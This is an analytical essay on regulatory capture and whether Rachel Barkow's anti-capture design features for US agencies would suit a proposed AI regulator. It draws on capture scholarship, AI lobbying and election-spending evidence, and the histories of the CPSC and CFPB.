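# Rachel Barkow's design features against regulatory capture, applied to proposed AI agencies

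## Regulatory capture and whether an AI agency would face it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler put forward the best-known version of the idea in 1971, arguing that industries acquire regulation and that it then works mainly for their benefit. Many of his followers concluded that governments should regulate less. Another response is to ask whether lawmakers can write an agency's founding statute in a way that makes capture less likely, a question that anyone proposing a new agency to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) has to face.

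Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010) examined how to protect American agencies in general from regulatory capture. In US law, an agency is independent if the President may dismiss its head or members only for cause, which typically means inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Barkow, a law professor at New York University, included the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among her examples. Independent agencies are also usually run by several members instead of a single head, and are exempt from review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which checks the costs and benefits of draft rules. Scholars and judges had written at length about removal protection, but Barkow thought this focus was misplaced, because keeping the President out is often not Congress's main reason for insulating an agency.

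Independence from "politics" is too broad a goal for an agency, since pressure from elected officials is also how voters hold it to account. Barkow found several narrower reasons for independence in the history of American agencies: expert and nonpartisan decisions, policy that stays steady from one election to the next, and sometimes simply rivalry between Congress and the President. Protection from capture concerns her most, and removal protection does not stop an industry from working through Congress or other agencies. She therefore considered the traditional features alongside five less noticed ones, which she called equalizing factors and which concern matters such as funding and staffing.

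### How firms gain the upper hand

One of the four channels of influence Barkow described is the courts. Firms have the money and staff to watch an agency closely and challenge any decision that hurts them, while members of the public each lose only a little from a weak rule and rarely notice. An agency would rather avoid years of litigation, so it may come to work with the side that can afford to sue. Public interest groups also bring cases, but on far smaller budgets. Barkow cites a 2005 study by Scott Furlong and Cornelius Kerwin, which found that businesses took part in rulemaking twice as much as public interest groups.

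Industry can also influence an agency through Congress, by contributing to campaigns and lobbying the committees that oversee the agency. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, from 1993 to 2001, described constant threats from Congress to cut the commission's budget if it pursued aggressive rules. One such threat came when the commission tried to make auditors more independent of their clients. The commissioners had protection against removal by the President, but this did not protect the commission's budget from Congress.

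In addition, agency heads often expect to enter or return to the industry they oversee after leaving government (the "revolving door"), and a reputation for harshness would not help them get hired. Finally, a regulator needs to know how an industry works and what it can do, and often only the industry has that information.

Barkow concedes that outsiders will sometimes struggle to tell whether a decision came from pressure or from the agency's own judgement. She sees this as a reason to build protections into the agency beforehand.

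### What would count as proof

For the purposes of agency design, Barkow defines capture in a footnote as responsiveness to the desires of the regulated industry. This definition is loose, since taken literally it would cover an agency that scrapped a useless form because firms complained about it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a much stricter test. They edited the volume partly because they were irritated by the dozens of claims of capture that followed the 2007–2009 financial crisis, most of which had little evidence behind them. Under their test, a critic must first offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn. The critic must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the critic must give evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough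 to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it, not just that firms had a motive or benefited.

One of the most quoted documents in the field, an 1892 letter from the corporate lawyer Richard Olney to a railroad president, fails this test. Olney advised against seeking the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. He expected the commission to calm the public and, as it aged, to adopt the railroads' point of view. Later scholars treated the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.

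Moss and Carpenter also insist that capture comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a wholly new agency and policy. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits, but the public is still better off than without it. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they express the distinction algebraically. Let *B* be a regulation's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the smallest net gain that would justify having the rule. The uncaptured rule is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ *η*, and capture is strong if it reduces the net gain so that *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*. Suppose that benefits are 100, costs are 60 and *η* is zero. Capture that destroys 30 units of value leaves a gain of 10 and is weak, while capture that destroys 50 leaves a loss of 10 and is strong. Whether capture is strong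 therefore depends on the rule's value as well as the amount of industry influence, so modest influence on a marginal rule can be strong capture while heavy influence on a very valuable rule can still be weak. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer from weak capture at most.

Stigler and his predecessors worried about entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades is corrosive capture, their term for firms getting rules loosened or left unenforced. Deregulation makes sense as a remedy for rules that exist to block newcomers, but under corrosive capture it would give the industry what it wanted. Even when corrosive capture is strong, replacing the agency may be better than deregulating.

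Using Barkow's broad definition of capture to draft a statute does little harm, because drafters cannot wait for proof of intent. Anyone who claims that an existing agency is captured should have to meet the stricter test, which requires that proof.

### Influence without a bargain

Barkow's channels mostly appeal to an official's interests, such as an easier life, a safe budget or a future job. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of the same volume, described influence that works through beliefs. He argued that regulators more readily adopt positions that come from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. His evidence comes largely from laboratory and field experiments. In one, trainees in a Swiss military programme trusted members of their own platoons more than others, although the platoons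 were assigned at random. In another, players offered more money to people the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz. None of these experiments took place inside an agency, so applying their results to regulators is an inference.

Kwak's banking examples show why this kind of influence is hard to prove. While a customer was suing Citibank over credit-card late fees, the bank's own regulator proposed a rule that classed such fees as interest, which left Citibank's fees subject to no state's law but South Dakota's. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The proposal looks like capture, but an official could have sincerely believed that a single set of rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak accepts that cultural capture often doesn't meet the volume's definition of capture and that in most cases nobody will be able to show that it decided the outcome.

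Complexity can tilt policy towards firms even if every official is honest and unimpressed by them. The political scientist Nolan McCarty modelled this in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, a legislature decides whether to delegate power to an agency, but the firm knows the effects of different policies and the agency can learn about them only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the subject grows more complex, outcomes move towards what the firm prefers. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also invests less in regulating itself, for fear that the agency will use the results against it. Moss and Carpenter conclude from McCarty's related chapter that industry-friendly results in a complex field do not prove capture, and may still be better for the public than a ban or no rules at all. This work bears on AI more directly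 than most of the capture literature does.

### Is the pressure on AI policy one-sided?

In another footnote, Barkow limits her argument to one-sided pressure, where organised interests face a dispersed public. Where powerful interests oppose each other, as labour and management do, she says that different design strategies may apply. A designer who borrows her features for an AI agency should therefore first check whether the agency would face one-sided pressure.

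The most direct early evidence comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with people from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and asked how industry was influencing US policy on general-purpose AI. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops such models. Interviewees saw a list of possible mechanisms of influence, could add others, and said which mattered most at the time.

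| Mechanism | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Framing the problem, or the default standards, to suit industry | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money or access | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selectively releasing facts | 9 |
| Status | Deference to technical experts and executives | 7 |
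| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stalling official processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with submissions | 1 |
| Private threats | Threats of lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

Most of the interviewees feared that rules would be too weak or absent, a concern about what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and most did not think that US policy was already captured. The 17 interviewees were not chosen at random, so the counts give a rough ranking at best. The lowest counts may also partly reflect timing. No regulation of general-purpose AI was in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union at the time, so firms had no enforcement to obstruct and few rules to fight in court. Some interviewees expected the revolving door to speed up once rules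 existed, and one expected it to reach a scale like that of the defence sector.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and funding researchers and auditors independently of industry. They also suggest independent review of rules, advisory boards or public advocates, stricter conflict-of-interest checks, and earlier access to policymaking for groups outside industry. Several of these overlap with Barkow's features, and Wei and colleagues cite her. Their interviewees had little faith in disclosure rules alone, and many thought no measure aimed specifically at cultural capture would work.

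Spending has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which implies that both had started from little more than $1 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million over the same six months, roughly their usual amounts. In the third quarter Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported. (The older companies lobby on plenty besides AI, so their totals overstate the pressure on this one subject.)

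Election spending is on a much larger scale. It goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, which found that the two leading AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and who lost his race. An OpenAI executive or investors in the company supplied much of Leading the Future's money. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such industry-backed groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

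Large sums do not show that pressure is one-sided, though, unless we also know what the other side has. By the best figure on this point, an older one that Wei and colleagues cite, industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Even this figure counts all industry as a single side, which it may not be.

Developers disagree about rules. One interviewee in the 2024 study thought that large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors would have to match them. Others described attempts to move legal duties from the companies that build models to those that deploy them. Deployers operate in almost every sector, and a bank or a hospital chain has its own lobbyists and good reason to push the duties back. By 2026 the disagreement had spread to elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South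 Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans with AI super PAC support lost in November, and that Public First, itself one of the two big networks, called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Barkow's condition assumes that there is no such organised money on the other side.

The public has also become harder to ignore. Sledge (2026), in the Intercept analysis *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. According to Bot Mutiny, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Candidates lose for many reasons, but a lobby that withholds money from close races probably suspects that its support is unwelcome.

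Still, popular support for regulation is weaker evidence against one-sided pressure than it looks, because a majority can want strict rules and have nobody representing it when an agency writes them. Carpenter and Moss cite a Harris poll, taken after the financial crisis, in which 69% of Americans wanted stricter regulation of banks and 67% wanted the same for consumer products. Yet consumer protection, including for financial products, is Barkow's main example of one-sided pressure. On the other hand, Moss and Carpenter report Gunnar Trumbull's case studies, in which consumers and other scattered groups organised far better than capture theory predicts. They also report work by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that mine-safety regulators grew more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. Public attention can therefore influence an agency, though it tends to rise after a disaster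 and then fade.

AI therefore seems to meet Barkow's condition in some areas but not others. The fight over whether Congress or the states should pass AI laws now involves angry voters and has funding on both sides. In an agency's daily work, however, firms would still hold most of the information and employ most of the technical staff. Disagreement among firms would not necessarily help the public. When a developer and a deployer argue over which of them must carry out a safety test, neither has much reason to ask whether the test is strict enough. Wei and colleagues also found that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI, and that many firms that backed regulation in public were much less supportive in private. A designer would do best to apply the condition to each of the agency's powers separately. A licensing rule might well set established developers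 against newcomers and open-source projects, while a power to inspect models before release, or to demand records that companies want to keep private, could put nearly all developers on the same side.

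## The design features Barkow compares

Barkow compares eight choices Congress faces when it sets up an agency: the three traditional marks of independence and her five equalizing features. Congress can adopt each feature separately. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed the founding statutes of American agencies and found no feature, not even removal protection, that every supposedly independent agency has.

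### Removal protection

An industry with allies in the White House can ask the President to pressure a regulator, who has more reason to give in if the President can fire them for refusing. Protection against removal weakens that threat. Most of the commentators Barkow cites think a President may not dismiss a protected official merely because the White House dislikes a lawful decision. Fixed terms also give officials time to learn the subject.

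Protected and unprotected officials differ less in practice than in law. Any dismissal hurts a President politically, which gives even unprotected heads some security, while protected officials usually resign without protest when a President asks them to. The average presidential appointee leaves after about two years anyway.

More importantly, presidents choose appointees for their loyalty. Vetting and party discipline let a president predict how a candidate will decide the issues that matter to the administration, so presidents seldom need to dismiss anyone. An official who broke with the party would also risk losing any later appointment. Barkow still thinks removal protection is worth having, but designers of American agencies may no longer have the option. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Supreme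 Court ended this protection in 2026 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and probably for similar commissions.

### Exemption from OIRA review

OIRA can press an agency to change a draft rule, or send the draft back. Government auditors found that review had led to significant or material changes in eight of the twelve rules they examined. When Barkow wrote, presidents chose to exempt from review the agencies that the Paperwork Reduction Act lists as independent. Datla and Revesz argue that a president may demand review of any agency's rules unless Congress has said otherwise, so a drafter who wants the exemption should write it into the agency's statute.

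Barkow describes the case that law professors Richard Pildes and Cass Sunstein made for OIRA review. They wanted independent agencies to come under some presidential authority, and they thought review could reduce short-sightedness, poor priorities, overreaction to sensational anecdotes and pressure from interest groups. OIRA brings economists and an outside perspective, and in 2009 its review added only about a month to the regulatory process.

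Barkow sides with Bagley and Revesz (2006), who found it implausible that industry would routinely capture agencies but never OIRA. A President needs money and votes, and organised industries can supply them. Review is also less transparent than an agency's own rulemaking, so a firm that has lost at the agency can try again with less public scrutiny. OIRA can weaken the rules agencies submit, but a captured agency may do harm by writing no rule at all, and review rarely corrects that. OIRA can send letters urging an agency to act, but it sent only 14 between 2001 and 2006.

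Bubb and Warren (2012) give an example of OIRA's review. In January 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a much tighter limit on ozone, and the proposal was dropped in September 2011 after OIRA reviewed it. This shows that OIRA has power, but not that it has been captured, since the White House may sincerely have thought the limit too costly. Some of Barkow's evidence that OIRA favours industry is also old, including a study from 1984, only a few years after the reviews began.

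Revesz later co-wrote a defence of OIRA on anti-capture grounds. In *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume, Livermore and Revesz (2013) point to OIRA's general remit, its role in coordinating agencies, the nature of cost-benefit analysis, and a tradition of drawing its directors from universities instead of interest groups. In *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, published in The Regulatory Review, they argue that a lobby that deals with one agency for years has much to gain from cultivating it, but less to gain from cultivating OIRA, which handles rules on every subject. They also deny that OIRA is simply the President's instrument, since its career staff often supervise the work of political appointees at the agencies. They accept that OIRA neglects agency inaction, and want it to examine rulemaking petitions that agencies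 have rejected or left undecided. Steinzor (2012) would instead end White House review of individual rules.

Who is right probably depends on the agency. A generalist reviewer may help where industry already dominates a specialised regulator. An agency with strong defences of its own has more to lose, because firms can undo at OIRA what they failed to prevent at the agency. (The argument about returns also looks weaker for a company so large that a dozen agencies regulate it, since that company has good reason to cultivate OIRA.)

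### Multimember leadership

A commission gives an industry several people to win over instead of one. Staggered terms stop a new President from replacing them all at once. Most commission statutes also allow no party more than a bare majority of seats, which is three of five at the FTC. Barkow argues that this balance counteracts the tendency of people who already agree to become more extreme when they deliberate together. It also means, in her view, that a member of the minority party can publish a dissent, which acts as a "fire alarm" for members of Congress and others who cannot follow every decision. Dissents tend to follow party lines, however. In one study of the Federal Communications Commission, partisanship accounted for roughly 75% of the decisions that were not unanimous.

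A balanced commission gives up some speed and clear responsibility, and the protection it offers does not last long. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush took an average of about 20 months to get majorities for their parties, after which commissions tend to follow the President's priorities. In many agencies the President can replace the chair sooner than that, and the chair often controls the staff and the agenda. The warning that dissenting members provide also depends on the parties disagreeing about the industry. If both parties seek the industry's support, the commission may have no member who wants to dissent.

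### Funding

Removal protection does not protect an agency's budget, as Arthur Levitt found. Some agencies may bypass the President's budget office and send their budget requests straight to Congress, but they still face the committees that industry lobbies. Independent funding avoids both. For example, mandatory fees on regulated firms fund the Federal Reserve and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors. Independent funding reduces democratic control, because budgets are one of the main ways elected politicians hold agencies to account. Barkow accepts this because politicians can still oversee the substance of what the agency does.

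In banking, fees made capture worse. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversaw national banks, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw national thrifts (savings institutions), and states oversaw the banks and thrifts they chartered. A firm could switch charters with little effect on its business, and its new regulator then collected its fees. This regulator shopping gave the OCC and the OTS a reason to please the firms they oversaw. Both overrode state consumer protection laws, which made federal charters more attractive, and then largely ignored the federal consumer laws.

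Barkow acknowledges that some scholars doubt whether bank regulators compete in this way. If she is right, though, the problem came from combining fees with the freedom to switch regulators. A firm that cannot switch gains no leverage from paying fees. Anyone who proposes to fund an agency through fees should therefore check whether a firm can avoid them by changing its legal form, its location or the label on its product.

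### Qualifications and later jobs

A statute can also require expertise, which narrows the pool from which a President can pick loyalists. Two of the PCAOB's five members must be certified public accountants, and at least two of the Surface Transportation Board's three members must have a professional background in transport. The head of the Food and Drug Administration needs scientific expertise in practice, and Barkow observes that its heads have often argued for drug regulation regardless of the President's position.

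However, experts can bring an industry's outlook with them. Moss and Carpenter describe a chapter in which Luigi Zingales asks whether special interests have captured academic economists. If they have, an industry can influence an agency through the profession that advises and staffs it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's chapter suggests that agencies can partly address this problem by developing their own scientific competence. He compared three public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers and found that the more independent agencies had done so. McCarty similarly recommends training and career paths that depend less on the regulated industry.

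The jobs officials expect to take next can also influence their decisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission knew of widespread abuses in mutual fund trading but acted only after New York's attorney general brought a case. Experts on the commission blamed the rapid movement of staff into private legal practice, which made it safer to avoid confrontation. One remedy is to restrict the jobs officials can take after they leave. Former PCAOB members may not practise before the board for a year, and Federal Reserve governors who leave before their terms end may not work for a member bank for two years. Stricter bans could drive away the experts an agency needs, although higher pay can offset this. Barkow expects such limits to reduce the incentive but not remove it, since an official can wait a year or two. A President can also usually find an expert who shares the administration's views.

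### Other federal agencies

Congress sometimes tells one agency both to promote an industry and to protect the public from it. The legal scholar Eric Biber, whose work Barkow cites, studied this kind of conflict at the Forest Service, which was responsible for both timber production and conservation. Timber production took priority because it was easy to measure and outside groups pressed for it. Congress eventually resolved a similar conflict in nuclear power by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to what is now the Department of Energy. Conflicting missions can also produce results that look like capture but aren't caused by it. Moss and Carpenter report Christopher Carrigan's finding about the Minerals Management Service, which had become a well-known example of capture. He found that the pressure on the agency came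 partly from voters and from legislators who had given it potentially incompatible aims.

An executive department's power to veto an insulated agency's rules can undo all the agency's other protections, because industry then only has to win over the department. Even a duty to consult carries some risk, because department officials learn of a planned rule early and can warn interest groups, who then have longer to organise against it. But consultation also brings in more expertise, and a second agency that takes the public's side may correct a captured one.

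Sharing enforcement does less harm than sharing rulemaking, as long as neither agency can stop the other from bringing a case. But each agency may wait for the other to act. Barkow says something similar happened before the financial crisis, and recommends naming the insulated agency as the primary enforcer.

Theorists disagree about whether dividing power prevents capture. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that collusion with the industry becomes more expensive when several regulators each hold part of the information. Moss and Carpenter reply that dividing power may backfire in highly complex industries. In McCarty's analysis, regulators of such industries mainly lack expertise, and spreading them across several agencies could make each agency more dependent on industry insiders. A designer therefore needs to know whether officials are more likely to collude with the industry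 or to lack expertise.

### States

Under a federal floor, an industry that captures the national agency still has to deal with every state that wants stricter rules. If federal rules override state law, capturing one agency is enough. The OCC and the OTS are Barkow's main evidence here. She argues that if states had been able to act, some of the damage from abusive lending would have been avoidable, and cites findings that institutions subject to state consumer laws had lower default rates. (Those institutions may have differed in other ways too.)

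States can help enforce federal law as well as write their own. Voters in most states elect the attorney general, who can build a reputation by suing firms that cheat consumers. Because the fifty attorneys general belong to different parties, some of them will usually be willing to act when a President is not. State enforcement surged, for example, during the deregulation of the 1980s. State attorneys general also add staff and money when a federal agency is willing to enforce the law but lacks the resources. Moss and Carpenter describe a more modest role for states, citing Susan Webb Yackee's study of the Department of Transportation, in which comments from state and local officials on draft rules offered a counterweight to business.

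All this deprives firms of the convenience of one national rule, and attorneys general can become beholden to powerful interests themselves. State action also remedies only corrosive capture, because a state that is free to be stricter cannot help a newcomer that a federal rule has shut out of the market.

### Political tools

Barkow accepts that regulation is political and wants to give the agency ways to win political fights, starting with information. A research office can study a danger, and the agency can use inspection or subpoena powers to obtain records that firms would rather withhold. Publishing what it learns can give voters a reason to care. Her examples include state sentencing commissions, which had the most success with legislators when they published the cost of different policies, because politicians could then present a reform as a way to save money.

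By default, agencies must clear their testimony to Congress with the White House budget office, which gives an industry's allies a chance to suppress bad news. Congress can waive that requirement. It can also place the agency under a sympathetic committee (for consumer finance, one concerned with consumers instead of banks) or require its head to have policymaking experience, in the hope that such a person will have friends in Congress. But those friends may leave office. By the time Michael Pertschuk moved from a senior staff job in Congress to head the FTC, the leading consumer advocates in Congress had left. Publication powers help only if the agency is still on the public's side, since a captured agency could use its research office to promote the industry's figures.

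### Public advocates and other internal critics

A public advocate argues the public's case before the agency, and how well this works depends heavily on who chooses the advocate. Each regional Federal Reserve Bank has directors who are legally required to represent the public, but banks elect some of them, and those who choose them must also consider agriculture, commerce and industry. Most of these directors have been business people with demanding jobs elsewhere. In 2010 the Boston bank's elected public directors came from the Kraft Group, a life insurer and a chain of warehouse stores. Barkow concludes that the regulated industry should have no part in choosing the advocate and that the work is full-time.

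State utility advocates come much closer to this. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, found that 33 states had set up publicly funded offices to represent consumers when a state commission sets electricity prices. The average office had only 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009, but it had the legal right to see everything the company filed, call its own witnesses and appeal to the courts. A commission that ignored the office's evidence risked having a court overturn its decision. In a 2006 Illinois case, the advocate's expert disputed a company's request for an 11% return on shareholders' money. The commission allowed 10.045%, below even the 10.19% its own staff had proposed.

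Across 1,349 rate reviews between 1980 and 2007, Fremeth and colleagues estimated that commissions in states with advocates allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower, other things being equal. This reduced the average company's operating income by $7.9 million a year but the average household's yearly bill by only $6.12. Households saved far more, about $42 a year, from a shift of costs to business customers, though this estimate is much less certain because it rests on just three states that created advocates after 1990. Elected politicians usually appoint the advocates, and households vote. An advocate may therefore mostly help one part of the public at the expense of another, so a statute should specify whom the office represents.

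This is still some of the best evidence for any of the features. According to *Agency Design and Political Control*, there is virtually no empirical work linking an agency's design to its behaviour, largely because the relevant features almost never vary within a single agency. Researchers can at least compare utility commissions that do the same job in states with and without an advocate. Barkow cites another such comparison, which found lower charges for basic telephone service where the advocate was independent than where the commission or the attorney general's office represented consumers. But electricity hearings depend on a few numbers that an expert can dispute, and an advocate may have less influence over decisions that are harder to quantify.

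Carpenter and Moss's volume adds critics whose job is to challenge the agency's thinking. Kwak proposed independent "devil's advocates" within agencies and academic advisory boards to review data and methods. Both are meant to counter cultural capture, which a ban on later jobs would not prevent. Both also need safeguards, since an agency could appoint a devil's advocate who is unlikely to challenge it or choose academics with industry funding. Daniel Schwarcz studied programmes that give consumers a voice in regulation and found that they work better when the representatives share a clear purpose and have both expertise and legitimacy. Elizabeth Magill favours wider review by the courts, but Moss and Carpenter note that this happens only after a rule is in place and someone with the right to sue has challenged it.

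Most of these measures are easiest to adopt when an agency is new. In *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, Bagley objected that she says little about agencies that industry has already captured, and that Congress might take a very long time to redesign them. He proposed an executive branch body that would investigate claims of capture with the inspectors general who already audit federal agencies, and procedures that would push Congress to act on its findings. This body would face the same pressures as the agencies it investigated, so its designers would have to make most of the same choices.

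## How the features fared in two consumer agencies

Barkow tested her argument on two US consumer protection agencies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress set up in 1972, had nearly every traditional mark of independence but few of the equalizing features. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had most of the equalizing features, but Congress created it in 2010, the year her article appeared, so she could only guess how it would fare.

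### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

President Nixon wanted the product-safety agency inside a cabinet department. Consumer groups doubted that he would put consumers ahead of business, and their allies in Congress secured an independent commission instead. Its five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, and the President could dismiss them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. When choosing commissioners, presidents had to consider candidates with a background in product safety. The commission was exempt from OIRA review and could bring its own cases. It covered about 10,000 products and could set safety standards, ban products and ask courts to order recalls.

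In its first five years the commission issued one safety standard, for swimming pool slides. After ten years it had issued seven.

Barkow's main explanation is a lack of money. Congress capped the commission's budget from the start, a limit most agencies did not face. Between 1975 and 1990, the budget fell 60% after inflation and the staff shrank by 41%. The commission closed offices, investigated less and collected less data. From 1993, Congress funded only three of the five commissioner seats, and it did not restore the other two until 2008.

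Two procedures meant to open the commission to outsiders helped industry instead. The first required the commission, when it wanted a new standard, to invite outsiders to draft the text, which it could then adopt or revise. Drafting cost so much that usually only industry groups with a financial stake could afford it. Industry also successfully challenged most of the commission's rules in court. The second procedure let anyone petition for a rule. The commission had 120 days to reply with reasons, and a court could then consider the question afresh. Petitions soon overwhelmed the staff, and many came from firms that stood to gain from a particular standard. This looks more like entry-barrier capture than corrosive capture. Congress eventually abolished the drafting procedure, and in 1981 it dropped the petition deadline and the court review.

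The commission could not easily appeal to the public either, because Congress had restricted what it could publish. Before releasing anything that would identify a manufacturer, it had to send the material to that manufacturer, allow 30 days for comments and take reasonable steps to check the material's accuracy. No other federal health or safety regulator had such a rule. The commission also had to keep secret the reports manufacturers filed about serious hazards in their own products.

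States could do little to make up for this. A state needed an exemption to keep a rule that differed from a federal standard, and the only state that applied for one did not get it. The commission had issued so few standards, though, that this restriction may have mattered less than the states' inability to enforce the federal law. In 2007 the attorney general of Illinois told Congress about a six-year effort to get Magnetix toys recalled, during which children suffered serious injuries. Her office found the toys still on sale more than 14 months after the first recall. Congress responded in 2008 by letting state attorneys general sue to stop the sale of products that break the commission's rules.

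A bipartisan study group had also proposed that the President appoint a Consumer Safety Advocate to argue for consumers before the commission, but Congress rejected the idea. Barkow admits that an advocate would have struggled to win support for such a poor agency, but thinks one might at least have made the agency better known.

### Capture or lack of money

Barkow and Bagley both call the commission captured. It is less clear whether it meets Carpenter and Moss's test. A count of standards does not show what the public interest required, since some of the missing standards might not have been worth their cost.

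The best evidence that industry deliberately shifted policy comes from the drafting of standards. Firms wrote many of the drafts, often controlled the result, and challenged rules they disliked in court. But their court victories are ambiguous evidence, because an overstretched agency may write rules that judges cannot uphold.

The budget cuts probably did more damage, and Barkow offers no evidence that manufacturers caused them. The White House budget office considered recommending abolishing the commission to President Carter and did recommend it to President Reagan, but Congress refused. A President who dislikes regulation in general could seek such cuts without any lobbying from toy makers.

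Bagley is more careful about the agency that oversees oil and gas pipelines. After an explosion in California killed seven people in 2010, he wrote that capture was only one possible explanation for the agency's poor record. The agency might also have lacked legal powers, money or competent staff, or the cost of preventing every explosion might have been too high. He added that industry pressure on Congress might or might not have caused any lack of money. The same caution applies to the CPSC. It was badly underfunded, and capture of its standard-setting is plausible, but the record does not show that industry caused the underfunding. Independent funding would have helped either way, but it would not have fixed the drafting procedure, which gave the work to whoever could pay for it.

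### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010

In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a financial regulator modelled on the CPSC. After the financial crisis, the Obama administration asked for a freestanding commission. Banks wanted existing regulators to keep the job, and the US Chamber of Commerce campaigned to stop the new agency. As a compromise, Congress put the bureau inside the Federal Reserve System, under a single director whom the President could dismiss only for cause.

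The bureau nevertheless got much of what the CPSC had lacked. The Federal Reserve gave it whatever amount the director judged reasonably necessary, capped from 2013 at 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. Firms could not escape the bureau by switching regulators. The bureau could send testimony to Congress without clearing it first, demand information from firms and publish the results in aggregate. States could pass stricter laws, and their attorneys general could enforce the bureau's rules. If the bureau declined to bring a case that another federal agency had recommended, that agency could bring it after 120 days.

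Barkow saw two weaknesses in the bureau's design. First, it had a consumer advisory board instead of a full-time public advocate, and the director chose the board's members and could ignore their advice. Second, a council made up mostly of financial regulators could veto any of the bureau's rules by a two-thirds vote if it thought the rule endangered the financial system. Barkow thought this veto was the greatest limit on the bureau's independence. A single member's objection could also delay a rule for up to 90 days. The council resembled one that the Chamber of Commerce had proposed, and one analysis concluded that the council would have vetoed an attempt to regulate nontraditional mortgages.

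### The fight over the bureau's director, money and staff

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lost some of its independence in *Seila Law* (2020), when the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the sole head of such an agency from dismissal. The Court struck out the protection but left the rest of the bureau intact. In 2024 it upheld the bureau's funding, rejecting the argument that the money had to come from Congress's regular appropriations, as Payment Expert's *US court blocks CFPB funding dispute* (2026) recounts. Nobody had designed the resulting arrangement, in which the bureau's money was safe from the yearly budget process but the President could dismiss at will the director who decided how much to request.

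In February 2025 President Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, who audits the bureau, reviewed what followed in *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026). Bureau leaders ordered staff to stop work, dismissed 182 probationary and temporary employees, and halted almost all of the bureau's 525 contracts. In April they tried to lay off about 87% of the workforce. Judges reversed or blocked most of these actions, but some effects lasted. For 16 days the bureau forwarded no consumer complaints to companies, and between February 2025 and January 2026 it opened only two new enforcement investigations. The inspector general did not judge whether the actions were legal, and could not interview the acting director or the chief legal officer.

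Congress then cut the funding cap from 12% to 6.5%. *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler, 2026), an internal memo by the bureau's deputy director, put the new cap at $466.8 million for fiscal year 2026. The previous year's budget had been $806.4 million, including $526.4 million for pay alone. Independent funding had spared the bureau a yearly budget fight, but Congress could still change the formula by ordinary statute.

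The administration also argued that the bureau could not lawfully ask for money because the Federal Reserve had been running at a loss. The statute lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and in November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel read this as profits. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this reading in December and called it a "transparent attempt to starve the CPFB of funding", as Fortune (2025) reported. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) defends the profits reading and argues that hers creates its own constitutional problem.

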